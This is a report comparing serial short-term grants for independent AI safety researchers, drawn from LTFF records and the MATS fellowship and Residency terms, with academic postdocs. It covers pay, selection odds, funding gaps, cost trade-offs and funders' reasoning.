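# Serial short-term grants for independent AI safety researchers, compared with academic postdocs

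## What the grants are and why they are compared with postdocs

AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. Most of the technical jobs are in experimental work. Researchers in these jobs test current models for dangerous abilities, train them to resist misuse, or try to trace which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Others work on theory, reasoning mathematically about systems that nobody has built yet. Policy researchers study what rules should govern AI development and how to enforce them.

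Most AI safety researchers have employers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists major AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits as the places where technical work is done. Governments now employ some researchers too, most visibly at the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 of them technical, across every organisation its author could find. The total is rough because the author estimated head counts from websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 people, replied that the centre had about 18. The count also includes almost nobody who works alone on a grant, although it lists the researcher Stephen Byrnes as an organisation of one.

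### Working without an employer

An independent researcher does research without an employer and lives on grants or stipends. John Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, got a first grant about a year later, and then wrote a guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. The guide uses "independent" to mean self-employed. The researcher has to pick the problem, work out a strategy and persuade a funder that the strategy makes sense. In the United States, the researcher also has to buy their own health insurance and usually has no unemployment insurance when the money stops. Wentworth also gives the word another sense, which leaves out people who are technically self-employed but follow a mentor's agenda. The employment definition includes them and is more useful for a question about careers.

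Wentworth's main argument for working independently is that researchers do not yet agree on how to frame the central problems. A newcomer who joins an existing team will probably inherit its framing, while one who works alone can try another. He compares the situation to optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from the ground up. Wentworth, who plainly enjoyed the arrangement, also describes practical advantages. Each grant application took him about a day, he usually had an answer within a month, and he avoided the parts of academic life that he found pointless.

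Other people work independently because no employer has hired them yet, or because none wants the particular research they do. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, opened a longer programme called the Residency in August 2026. One of its tracks, which MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes as a staff researcher path, is especially for people who "can't find an obvious home" for their research. A grant record looks the same whether someone chose to work alone or ended up doing so for lack of a job, so the distinction matters throughout the rest of this report.

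Short-term grants are funded mostly by charity and pay one person's living and research costs, usually for six to twelve months. For years the best-known source was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and young organisations from 2017 until its managers announced its end in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds has since opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts applications from individuals.

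### From fellowship to the next application

Many independent researchers start with a fellowship such as MATS, which brings fellows to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks, pays them a stipend and houses them or helps with the rent. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months to continue their project. The extension used to depend more on outside money. In an earlier MATS call for applicants, it lasted four months and admission depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and on securing external funding, so a fellow could need a grant within weeks of finishing the first phase. The same call listed what alumni had gone on to do, including independent research funded by the LTFF, jobs at AI companies and founding new organisations.

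For example, a fellow might start in January, finish the main phase in March and take a six-month extension through September. Over the summer, the fellow applies to a fund and wins a nine-month grant, which lasts through June. By spring, the fellow needs to apply again, either to a different funder or for a renewal, which is a new grant from the same funder to continue the work and normally requires a fresh application. If the decision comes late or the application is rejected, the fellow has a funding gap between one award and the next.

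After eighteen months, this person has held three awards from perhaps two sources and has had no employer. A chain is two or more temporary awards held in succession by one person, from one funder or several.

Researchers on serial grants can still look for jobs. Jay Bailey, a MATS alumnus who later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, describes receiving funding after the fellowship for a project with a collaborator from the programme, and getting further in hiring processes during that period than before.

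### The postdoc

Academic science has a much older kind of temporary research post, the postdoc, which researchers take after a doctorate, usually at a university. The official American definition, a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training", comes from a letter that Ruiz Bravo and Olsen wrote for the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, the country's two main funders of university science. The National Academies' *The Disconnect Between the Ideal and Reality* (2014) describes an ideal postdoc, in which the researcher learns new techniques under a senior scientist, publishes, makes contacts and leaves after a limited time for a full-time research job, often as a professor. The senior scientist gets skilled and fairly cheap labour in return. The National Academies also point out that "postdoc" names a period of life rather than a particular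 job, so people can disagree about whether it is the last stage of an education or the first stage of a career. Ginther and Rosenbloom's *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (2025) adds that most postdocs draw their pay from a professor's research grant and depend on that professor for support.

A chain of AI safety grants resembles a postdoc in that both have fixed terms, tend to come early in a research career, and may leave the person looking for another award when the current one runs out. MATS makes this comparison in its announcement of the MATS Residency. One track is for recent PhDs who want an alternative to a conventional postdoc, and another is for researchers who want a two-year staff role "rather than a PhD or postdoc". The first track is also open to MATS alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" (a company that builds the most advanced AI systems),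 which suggests that some may use it while they wait for such a job.

Critics of postdocs worry that researchers spend them waiting. *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (2024) remarks that writers on the subject mostly describe the postdoc in passive terms, as a period of waiting or of probation. These are different complaints, since a person on probation is still proving something, while a person who is merely waiting may have proved it long ago. The US National Research Council's *Trends in the Early Careers of Life Scientists* (1998) made the second complaint when it described young biologists in a "holding pattern", who had finished long apprenticeships and still had no permanent full-time position in their science.

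Precarity is insecurity of income and career that comes from temporary or unprotected work. The OECD's *Reducing the precarity of academic research careers* (2021) uses "research precariat" for postdocs on fixed terms with no prospect of permanent or continuous employment. Nearly everyone on a chain of short-term grants is precarious in the ordinary sense, since their income has an end date and the next award is uncertain, but they are not necessarily queueing for anything. A freelance illustrator, for example, has a precarious living and may not want to join a firm.

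### Three conditions

A holding pattern, then, is a run of temporary awards that someone holds while waiting for a lasting post, and that goes on longer because few such posts are open. Three conditions have to be true of the same person over the same stretch of time:

1. The person holds successive temporary awards.
2. The person wants a lasting post during that time.
3. The person stays on temporary awards because lasting posts are scarce, and not because the training is unfinished.

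The word "lasting" has to be used loosely. The National Research Council put "permanent" in quotation marks and conceded that no employment is guaranteed. It used the word for careers as an independent scientist in a university, company, government body or private research institute, as opposed to positions that people hold while aiming for something else. The equivalent in AI safety is an open-ended job at a company, nonprofit, university or government institute, though any of these can lay people off or close.

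Ana and Ben are invented researchers who went through the same fellowship, the same six-month extension and then two one-year grants from the same fund, so a list of awards would show identical histories. Ana doesn't want a job. She thinks no employer would let her run her research programme, she turned down an approach from a nonprofit last year, and she would be happy if her grants lasted five years. Ben applies for jobs every month. He has reached the last round twice, and would give up the rest of his grant immediately if either employer offered him the job.

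Ana meets the first condition but not the second. If her circumstances are a problem, the problem is precarity, and longer grants would mostly fix it. Longer grants would make Ben's life easier but wouldn't give him what he wants.

Ben's case is also uncertain. Suppose both employers told him that he was promising but had never run a project from start to finish, and he is using the current grant to do exactly that. He is then in training, much as the official definition of a postdoc intends, and a third grant might be money well spent. If instead both employers told him that they would have hired him had they had two openings, he is just waiting for a post. The two answers can be hard to tell apart. When a hundred people apply for one job, an employer can ask for experience that it would never have demanded of ten applicants, so a shortage of posts can look to the candidate like a gap in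 his CV. The test is therefore whether employers would hire him as he is now if they had more posts to fill.

80,000 Hours attributes the difficulty of getting AI safety jobs to a shortage of managers. If that is the cause, more grant money for individuals would increase the number of people waiting for jobs without creating more jobs. MATS does not say why some alumni are "temporarily unable" to join a frontier lab. A hiring freeze would meet the third condition, but a delayed visa would not.

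### What could show each condition

The first condition is the easiest to check, because funders publish lists of grants and fellowship programmes publish their terms. But a chain can pass through several funders, so checking it means matching names across lists, and an extension paid by a fellowship will not appear in a grant fund's database. EA Funds also says that the Transformative AI Fund will leave a grant out of its public database when the work needs privacy, and count it only in the totals. A blank year in someone's record could therefore be a funding gap, a job, or a private grant.

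The second condition has to be judged from what people say they want, in interviews, surveys and public posts, or from what they do, such as applying for jobs, because payment records don't show it. The MATS Residency application includes a short question about what the applicant would do if not offered a place, and the answers would quickly distinguish applicants like Ana from applicants like Ben. Public statements are weaker evidence, because people who live on grants have some reason to sound committed when a funder may be reading. Answers also depend on when people are asked. *The Postdoc Queue* (Andalib, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2018) treats postdocs as people in a line who leave by getting a professorship or giving up, and assumes that the great majority join wanting the professorship. It warns that a survey of current postdocs will include some who have already lost interest, so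 the survey can understate how many wanted the post at the start. Follow-ups of former grantees can instead overstate how many wanted a job from the start, because someone who takes one after two grants may have wanted it all along or may simply have received a good offer.

The third condition is the hardest to test. The direct method is to ask people why they stayed. The National Research Council did this in a 1981 study, discussed by Ginther and Rosenbloom, in which doctorate holders could report that they had prolonged a postdoc for lack of other employment. Respondents know only part of the answer, since rejected applicants rarely learn whether the employer had too few posts or thought them unready. It helps to compare their answers with the number of openings, the accounts of people who do the hiring, and the time people spend on temporary awards when hiring picks up. A long average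 stay is also ambiguous. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite the view of the economist Benjamin Jones and colleagues that science has become more complex and so takes longer to learn, which would lengthen postdocs even if professorships were plentiful.

Funding shocks offer another kind of evidence. When a big donor vanishes, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, what grantees do next helps show what options they had. If most of them move into lasting research jobs within a few months, those jobs were available and the grantees had preferred grants. EA Funds seems to expect something like this on a small scale, since it warns that applicants who cannot get money in time may turn to safer options such as a PhD or a secure job. It matters whether the secure job is in AI safety. A researcher who leaves for an ordinary software job has found an income, but the lasting posts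 described in the second condition may have been just as scarce as before.

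## What grant records and programme terms show

Public records document successive temporary awards, the first condition of a holding pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund published the recipient, amount and purpose of most of its grants, and MATS publishes the terms on which its fellows can stay on. Until the fund closed in 2026, the two paid for much of the route from a first fellowship to a second or third grant.

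### The terms of an LTFF grant

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the fund's work from January 2022 to April 2023. In that period the fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. Grants ranged from $745, to help someone take part in a training programme, to $401,537 for a research centre. Many were stipends for one person. In September 2022, for example, Nicky Pochinkov received $50,000 for six months of theoretical research begun at MATS.

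The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that managers did not reject at a first look, which implies that they rejected about a quarter at that stage. The median applicant had an answer in 29 days, but Bergal and colleagues do not give the spread. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

Almost anyone with relevant skills could apply to the fund. It wanted people at the start of a career, people considering a move into the field and people with several years' experience. Applicants had to show that they could do the work, through past jobs, credentials or just a remarkable application. A postdoc normally requires a doctorate, whereas the fund would pay someone to find out whether they liked research. Several awards in the period paid for three or four months of study.

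The fund set pay at roughly 70% of industry pay, a rule of thumb that Caleb Parikh, who directed EA Funds, explains in an appendix to the same report. The manager handling an application estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that figure with the amount requested. If the two were close, the applicant got the amount requested. Otherwise the manager might change it, more readily downwards than upwards. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, wanted a rate high enough that strong researchers would not all leave for industry, and low enough to deter people who saw a grant as easy money with little supervision.

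Someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would therefore get about $140,000 for a year, or $70,000 for six months. But Habryka also thought that self-employed people should be paid 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover the insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer would handle. It is unclear how consistently managers added this on top of the 70%. If they did, the same person would get $168,000 to $196,000, most or nearly all of the industry salary. If they didn't, the $140,000 grant would be worth about as much as a salaried job at $100,000 to $117,000.

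Managers had little time to follow up on past grants and expected to look closely at a grantee's results when they applied for renewal. Reapplying therefore works like an annual review, except that it often happens twice a year and the reviewer can end the grantee's income.

### What self-employment costs

The fund expected full-time work but provided no health insurance, office or operational support. Parikh concedes that its stipends often offered less financial security than a full-time job.

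In the United States, a researcher who takes a grant as an individual usually counts as self-employed. Self-employed people pay the full payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, half of which an employer would otherwise pay. They often get health insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces and can buy disability insurance separately. They save for retirement in individual accounts without employer contributions, and any holiday they take comes out of the grant period. Congress extended unemployment insurance to self-employed people during the pandemic in 2020, but only temporarily.

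Successive grants also make income uneven. One American grantee received 26 months' pay in a single calendar year. Under cash accounting, the whole sum would have counted as that year's income and pushed the grantee into a higher tax bracket. The grantee instead used accrual accounting, which counts income when it is earned rather than when it arrives, to spread the money over the period it was meant for.

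Other countries can tax these grants less. A grantee in Brazil consulted a tax lawyer, who concluded that an LTFF grant was exempt from income tax there because the recipient performs no services for the funder. Sweden exempts similar stipends if the funder pays them as a lump sum, but taxes them if it pays monthly. A $50,000 award paid as a lump sum can therefore leave a grantee with noticeably more money after tax in Stockholm than in Boston.

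Researchers without an employer also have nobody to sponsor a work visa. MATS reports that its fellows can get a visa for up to six months of independent research in London, while the United States typically limits visits by non-citizens to three months. Nearly half of the people on MATS's 2024 extension worked remotely, mostly citing visas and personal reasons.

### Chains in the records

Alexander Turner's is the best-documented chain. When Habryka recommended a year of full-time pay for him in 2023, he listed the fund's earlier awards:

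| Year | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $30,000 | Research on when AI designs would seek power over their surroundings |
| 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising how an AI system could avoid unwanted side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Twelve-month supplement to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| 2023 | $115,411 | Project by a team of five, with Turner leading |
| 2023 | $220,000 | Full-time stipend for a year |

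Only the last of the five awards made over four years pays a full-time salary for one person. The 2022 award topped up money from another institution, and the team shared the fourth. Someone who appears five times in a funder's records may therefore have depended on that funder for only a year.

The 2023 stipend also shows how past work can help with renewal. Habryka disagreed fairly strongly with the directions Turner had chosen for most of his career, and was never very excited about them. But he ranked the grants among the best the fund had made in recent years, because the work was good and had partly changed his mind. A first-time applicant with the same plan would have had no such record to rely on. The decision is dated April 2023, but Bergal and colleagues, who quote the fund's reserves as of 3 July, still describe the stipend as unpaid.

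In April 2023 the fund granted Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, paid the other half. If the institute paid the same amount, her stipend was about $100,000 a year. She applied to the fund once for the 24 months. She had already received a similar sum from it in late 2020. Few stipends for independent research in the fund's tables run beyond a year.

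John Wentworth's awards lengthened as he became better known. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $35,000 for him to test a hypothesis about how different minds come to use the same concepts. Later that year the fund recommended $50,000 for six months of general research, but passed the application to a private funder because it was unsure that a charity could pay for such open-ended work. A count of the fund's own payments would therefore miss this grant. In September 2022 he received $180,000 for a year, and in January 2024 he received $200,000 for another year.

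The fund supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who cover its grants from May 2023 to early 2024. During that time, Smith's group published well-regarded work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable patterns inside language models. The fund was evidently happy with Smith, but it did not lengthen the grants.

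EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across all of the organisation's funds, but repeat recipients in it have not been counted, so it does not yet show how common such chains are. A hand count of the two payout reports, which cover January 2022 to April 2024, found roughly 250 named people, of whom 36, or about one in seven, appear more than once.

Twelve of the 36 received at least one award for something other than their own research or study, such as running events, making videos or travelling to conferences. The other 24 each received at least two awards for research or study. Among those awards with a reported length, six months was the most common (15 awards), followed by twelve months (10). Another 11 lasted four months or less, one lasted nine months, and none lasted more than a year.

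One in seven is a minimum for the share of repeat recipients. In the first period, 52 grantees asked the fund to publish nothing about them, and others appear only as "Anonymous". Someone with a first award in 2021 and a second in 2022 counts once, as does someone whose next grant came from another funder. Joseph Bloom, who got $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research on the inner workings of AI models, later received money elsewhere and so does not count as a repeat recipient. The count also ends in April 2024, before people with the newest grants could have returned for another. Many of the 250 wanted only a laptop, a course or a plane ticket, and never meant to live on grants.

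The dates also show gaps between some grants. Pochinkov's six-month award from September 2022 would have run out around March 2023 if it began immediately, and the next award, for twelve months, came that October. Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on the same autoencoder research as Smith, received a six-month grant in October 2022 and the next one a year later. Either may have had a fellowship, a job or savings in between, or may have started late. By contrast, Lucius Bushnaq shared a six-month award with a colleague from January 2023, and a four-month award followed in May, before the first would have expired.

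Few entries mention waiting for a position. In the 2021 round Adam Gleave, a fund manager, recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in computer science. Gleave noted that Shimi wanted to work at an organisation in the long term but had found it particularly hard to get a position during the pandemic, and judged it reasonable to support him for a year "while he searches for positions". This is very close to a holding pattern, although it was a single award rather than a series. Bloom's case is similar. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated it, encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations, thought the competition was likely to keep him from being hired, and was glad to fund his independent research if he was not.

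An anonymous grant from March 2023 gave someone $12,000 to live on for two months before joining a US think tank. The recipient was waiting to start a job they had already secured, and nothing in the record suggests that a shortage of jobs prolonged the wait.

### The MATS extension

A MATS fellow's next award after the main phase is usually the extension, and its terms have improved a lot. The fellowship itself pays about $5,000 a month. The summer 2026 round offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. The autumn round, the first since MATS moved to three cohorts a year, paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks.

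While the extension still lasted four months, fellows had to find outside funding, which generally came from the LTFF or from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. In spring 2024 MATS also required a good research plan, so fellows needed approval from two organisations to take up the extension. The LTFF's tables for March and April 2024 include several of these stipends, ranging from $15,075 to $62,150 for four months' work. Some were awarded in April, when the extension began. Extension fellows who worked from the shared office in London also received individual invoices for their desks.

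MATS moved to six to twelve months in summer 2025 and now funds the extension itself, so researchers make one fewer outside application. A researcher who goes from a MATS extension to a first outside grant therefore appears in the grantmaker's records as a newcomer.

MATS has published several figures for how many people continue, and they have different denominators:

| Cohort | Figure | Share of whom |
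|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 36 of 50 (72%) | Fellows who applied for the extension |
| Summer 2025 | 75 of 98 (77%) | Everyone in the cohort |
| Stated in the call for summer 2026 | About 75% | All fellows |
| "Recent cohorts" | Roughly 80% | Fellows who applied for the extension |

At an 80% acceptance rate, about 94 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort would have had to apply to stay on for 75 to be accepted. This estimate is rough because the 80% covers more than one cohort, but most fellows now appear to try to stay on. The published figures don't show whether they do so because the research needs more time or because they have nowhere else to go.

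MATS's retrospective on the 2024 extension has some evidence from small samples. Sixteen of the 36 fellows answered a survey at the end, most of them based in London, and 18 took part in interviews or surveys about five months later. Almost all of the fellows gave momentum as their reason for extending, since after ten weeks they had barely got going and were far from having publishable results. About three-quarters later published something, counting blog posts and code.

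Nearly all survey respondents also hoped to join an existing organisation, about 43% as their first choice and 56% as their second, which MATS says conflicts with the limited number of positions. At least 60% worried about their technical readiness, and some cited employers who ask for three to five years of engineering experience. Both explanations for a long chain of grants, too few posts and unfinished training, therefore appear in this group of 16. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. Five months after the extension, a third of the 18 were doing independent research and three had no paid work.

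### The MATS Residency

The Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Residents get medical, dental, vision and life insurance, a pension scheme or its American equivalent, paid leave, help with visas and up to $25,000 towards relocation. There is no preset limit on computing costs. MATS describes the benefits as those of "employees", so a Resident would no longer be an independent researcher in the usual sense, but the post would still have an end date.

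The three tracks suit people at different stages of finding a lasting post. Bridge is for recent PhDs and for alumni who cannot yet join a frontier lab. It lasts 6 to 24 months and includes a Placement Desk, which tracks openings and writes referral letters. Bridge is the track most like an ideal postdoc, because MATS expects people to leave for somewhere else and helps them do it. Anchor, the staff researcher track, lasts one to two years, and applicants must explain why they would choose it over a PhD, a postdoc or another role. Incubation is for founders of new research agendas or organisations.

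In a short guide to choosing a track, MATS recommends Bridge or perhaps Anchor for people who mainly need stability, and suggests that people who lack only funding or computing power "consider a grant". Ana, the invented researcher who is happy working on her own, might do well in Anchor if she were willing to spend a third of her time in a MATS office. Ben, who wants a job, would be better off in Bridge.

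A Residency may be less secure than its length suggests. Residents work in blocks of about 12 weeks, and a panel reviews their work at the end of each block. According to MATS's *How it works*, the advisers on the panel may make a "recommendation on continued support". The advisers are meant to help, and MATS stresses that Residents keep control of their research, but it does not say whether a poor review can end someone's pay early. Nobody has yet been through the process. MATS planned to interview shortlisted candidates in the first week of December 2026 and to start the first Residents in early 2027.

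The programme offers up to 30 places a year, open to applicants from inside and outside the field. Three fellowship cohorts the size of summer 2025's would produce nearly 300 fellows in the same year. The programme accepts applications only during set windows, unlike a fund that takes them all year round. The first window closed on 31 October 2026 and the next opens in March 2027, so a fellow who missed the October deadline and whose extension ends in January will need other money until spring at the earliest.

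### Fifteen months, three decisions

A fellow who is admitted to the 12-week main phase of a fellowship, then to a six-month extension, and then receives a six-month grant has passed three selections and has just under 15 months of pay. A postdoc appointed for two years passes one selection and has 24 months of pay. To reach 24 months on six-month grants, the fellow needs two more approvals, which makes five selections in all.

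Published acceptance rates give a rough idea of a fellow's chance of continued funding. If 80% of applicants get the extension, and the grant application that follows succeeds at the LTFF's 2022–23 rate (37.4% of all applicants, or 50% of those who passed initial screening), a fellow already in the programme has a 30 to 40% chance of being paid through month 15 by this route. That is probably too pessimistic, because people who have finished an extension should be stronger than the average applicant and can apply to several funders. But even with an 80% chance at each decision, the chance of winning the extension and three grants in a row would be about 41%.

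Waiting for a decision can also leave a fellow without income. Suppose the fellow reapplies two months before the six-month grant runs out. If the funder takes 29 days, a rejected fellow still has about a month of funding in which to find something else. If the funder takes 90 days, the answer comes a month after the grant ends, so even a successful applicant goes unfunded for that month plus however long the payment takes.

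A one-month gap after a six-month, $50,000 grant stretches the money over seven months and cuts effective pay from about $8,300 to $7,100 a month. An applicant who waits through that month without income and is then rejected is worse off. Applying earlier can avoid the gap, but if a decision takes 90 days, the researcher has to apply by the halfway point, with three months of results to show a reviewer who will judge the renewal largely on results. On a twelve-month grant, a researcher who applied 90 days before the end would have nine months of work to show.

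Waits of one month and of several months are both plausible. The LTFF's median response time was 29 days during a period when it was busy but still had money, and one person who applied at the end of April 2023 had heard nothing four months later. EA Funds has promised no response time for the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, and has warned applicants that decisions will be slower in its first months.

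## What funders and researchers say about short grants

Grant records list amounts and dates but seldom the reason an award is short. The LTFF's managers came close to giving a reason in December 2020, while answering questions from the public. One questioner had noticed that the fund rarely paid the same person a second or third time, and worried that grantees would run out of money and go back to "safe" work at a university or an established organisation.

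Adam Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew grants as long as the grantee was making strong progress and independent work was still their best option, and he named two people whose grants it had just renewed. He expected most grants not to be renewals, though, because many paid for a one-off project or a move between fields. He said the bar also tended to be higher for a renewal than for a first grant, because the fund knowingly backed projects that might well fail, in the hope that a few would do very well, and did not want to pay for the failures twice. Oliver Habryka said that he too was worried about the lack of lasting support, that the fund had no great solution, and that its process carried a lot of unnecessary uncertainty and risk.

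### Testing people cheaply

A short grant lets a funder find out whether someone is good at research before paying for years of it. Linch Zhang (2023), one of the fund's managers, listed this among its purposes in an appeal for donations, writing that early money would let applicants "test their fit" and prepare to approach funders that make larger grants. Earlier, when Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked people who lived on grants whether they had any job security, Zhang replied that a test can be worth paying for even if the person has only a 20% chance of being amazing.

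Suppose a fund supports ten newcomers, two of whom will turn out to be strong, and a year of one person's work costs $100,000, which is also Zhang's rule of thumb. Two-year awards for all ten cost $2 million. Six-month awards for all ten cost $500,000, and another 18 months for the two strong researchers costs $300,000. The fund then spends $800,000 in total and still gets two years of work from each strong researcher. The $1.2 million it saves would pay for 24 more six-month tests.

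The saving from short grants looks worse if insecurity drives away strong researchers, who are the most likely to leave because they have the best offers elsewhere. A donor once suggested that the LTFF could support 14 researchers in three-month instalments instead of 10 paid up front. One of the fund's managers answered that even a twelve-month grant was "already quite rough", that some grantees would leave for universities or companies, and that many of the rest would spend much of their time looking for jobs. If each of the 14 lost more than two-sevenths of their working time to job hunting, together they would get less done than the 10.

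The same worry can go into the example. Let r be the share of strong researchers who stay after the first six months. The ten tests cost $500,000 whatever happens, and each strong researcher who stays costs another $150,000. The fund keeps 2r strong researchers, so the cost of each is:

$500,000 / 2r + $150,000 = $250,000 / r + $150,000

Two-year awards cost $1 million per strong researcher, assuming nobody leaves. The two figures are equal when r is 250/850, or about 29%.

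| Scheme | Strong researchers who stay | Total cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year awards | 2 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Six-month tests, all strong people stay | 2 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Six-month tests, 75% stay | 1.5 | $725,000 | $483,000 |
| Six-month tests, 50% stay | 1 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Six-month tests, 25% stay | 0.5 | $575,000 | $1,150,000 |

Short grants cost more per strong researcher kept only if insecurity causes more than two-thirds of the strong researchers to leave. Even when short grants cost less per researcher, the fund keeps fewer strong researchers. If half of them leave, two-year awards would have kept one more person for an extra $1.35 million.

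Whether that is a good price depends on what else the fund could do with the money. If money is short and there are plenty of promising applicants, the fund should test more of them. Testing three groups of ten would cost $1.95 million and leave it with three strong researchers, one more than the two-year awards would have kept for $2 million. If the original ten were the only people worth testing, the fund would have lost half of its best people to save money that it has no equally good way to spend.

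AI safety funders have sometimes been short of money and sometimes short of good projects or organisations to fund. Wentworth reported in 2021 that the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. By the summer of 2023 Zhang was appealing for donations, and Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the projects in a batch he had just read, many more than the fund could afford. In 2026 EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund because it expected a lot of charitable money to arrive soon and thought the field had too few organisations to use it. The case for longer awards is stronger in years like 2021 and 2026 than in years like 2023.

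The break-even point also depends on how much the fund already knows about the applicants. If five of the ten are strong, short grants stop being cheaper once retention falls below 40%. If eight are strong, the threshold is about 63%. If the fund is sure that all ten are strong, it has nothing to test, and losing even one of them makes short grants worse value.

All of this assumes that six months is long enough to tell who is strong. A fund that wrongly renews two of the eight weaker grantees spends another $300,000, and one that wrongly turns down a strong grantee loses that person just as if they had left. JJ Hepburn, who ran a charity that applied to the LTFF, thinks funders cause some of these mistakes themselves. Hepburn advises them to fund a project fully or reject it, rather than underfund it "to see how it goes" and then be disappointed.

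One independent researcher with a year or two of funding argued that funding a single project assumes someone can leave a career for a year, do the project and go back. But they may need a year of study before they can do the project well, and after two years away they can lose most of their chances in the old career. Zhang partly answers this in his reply to Wagner, where he says he expects most independent researchers in the area to have skills that pay well elsewhere. Programmers are probably more likely than philosophers to have such skills.

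### Something to show employers

Gleave also argued that short grants help people whom employers are reasonably reluctant to hire. Firing someone is bad for morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time, so employers avoid candidates who might turn out to be either excellent or hopeless. A funder can take that risk instead, and a period of paid independent work gives the candidate a portfolio that makes hiring them less risky for the next employer.

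Another participant in the 2020 session objected that there were not enough openings, and that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of how well the person would have done. Asya Bergal, also a manager at the time, agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too. He often saw extremely talented people fail to get into AI doctoral programmes who, he was sure, would have had an offer a few years earlier. But he still described the grants as a "bridge" for people who did not quite meet the hiring bar yet but probably would within a few years.

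These remarks are the closest the funders come to giving evidence for the third condition of a holding pattern, that people stay on temporary awards because long-term jobs are scarce. Two grantmakers believed that capable applicants lacked jobs because there were too few openings. However, they based this on applications to a fund and to universities, without seeing any employer's hiring records.

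A portfolio helps Ben, the invented researcher who applies for jobs every month, get ahead of other candidates. But if the number of posts stays the same, just as many people are left waiting. Gleave seems to have seen this, because he said that if organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster than have a large share of the field working independently for the long term.

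The fund continued to treat its grants partly as support for job-seekers. In late 2024, before MATS paid for its own extensions, Zhang wrote in a defence of the LTFF that more than two-thirds of the fellows in each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund. A grant let them do useful research and build a track record while they applied for jobs.

### Doubts about working alone

Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently. Before funding someone to do so for long, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. An employer can provide structure and mentorship, and he thought years spent outside one would hurt people who later wanted a traditional career. Other managers worried more about perverse incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people outside them. One manager, who objected to being called sceptical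 of independent researchers, still thought independent work was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who would waste their abilities on it and have a bad time. A short grant limits how long such people spend working independently.

A critic asked why the fund did not worry as much about graduate school, which can also waste talent and make people miserable, and lasts five to ten times as long. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but did not think the risk grows in proportion to its length, since many people quit a doctorate that doesn't suit them. A participant in the 2020 session objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors either, and that an organisation is in a way a permanent collaboration between independent researchers. Gleave said that he could become more excited about long-term independent work if independent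 researchers formed flourishing communities.

Short grants do not relieve the loneliness of independent research, however, and a researcher without a supervisor still has none when applying for another six months. In his 2023 appeal, Zhang wrote that one drawback of the fund was that it offered grantees much less guidance than the head of even a moderately sized organisation can. A year later he wrote that the experience of being a grantee could often be "quite poor", and that trainees probably gained a lot from more mentorship and a structured programme. He was glad that fellowships were taking over part of the fund's role.

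If isolation is the problem, a mentor or a desk among colleagues would help, and a funder could attach either to a two-year grant as easily as to a six-month one. Gleave's doubt is a good reason for a fund to be selective about whom it pays to work alone, but a weaker reason to keep those people on short grants.

### Researchers outside the AI companies

In his late-2024 defence, Zhang also argued that the field needs some researchers outside the AI companies who can disagree with them or point out irresponsible behaviour. The companies pay for a large share of technical safety work through their own safety teams, which makes it harder for people in the field to criticise them. Even outsiders may hold back if they hope to work at one of the companies. Zhang acknowledged that his fund could not solve this alone. A budget of $1 million a year, split between newcomers and established people,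 would support about five to ten people in training and two to five full-time independent researchers.

The argument supports paying people outside the companies but gives no reason to pay them for only six months. Zhang says the trouble starts when someone wants a company job, and a grant that is about to end gives its holder a good reason to want one. A researcher with three years of money can risk annoying a possible employer. Grantees also come to depend on the fund. Hepburn knew of at least one person who had drafted a post about a bad experience as an applicant and did not feel comfortable publishing it.

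Researchers can work outside AI companies without being self-employed. Geoffrey Irving left the AI company DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he had expected to set technical safety research aside, because he thought most of it fitted better inside a company with deeper access to advanced models. He now calls that "a bad take" and says independent research matters. By "independent" he means outside the companies, and his own example is a government institute that employs its researchers. His account therefore supports Zhang's case for outside research, but not the case for grants to individuals.

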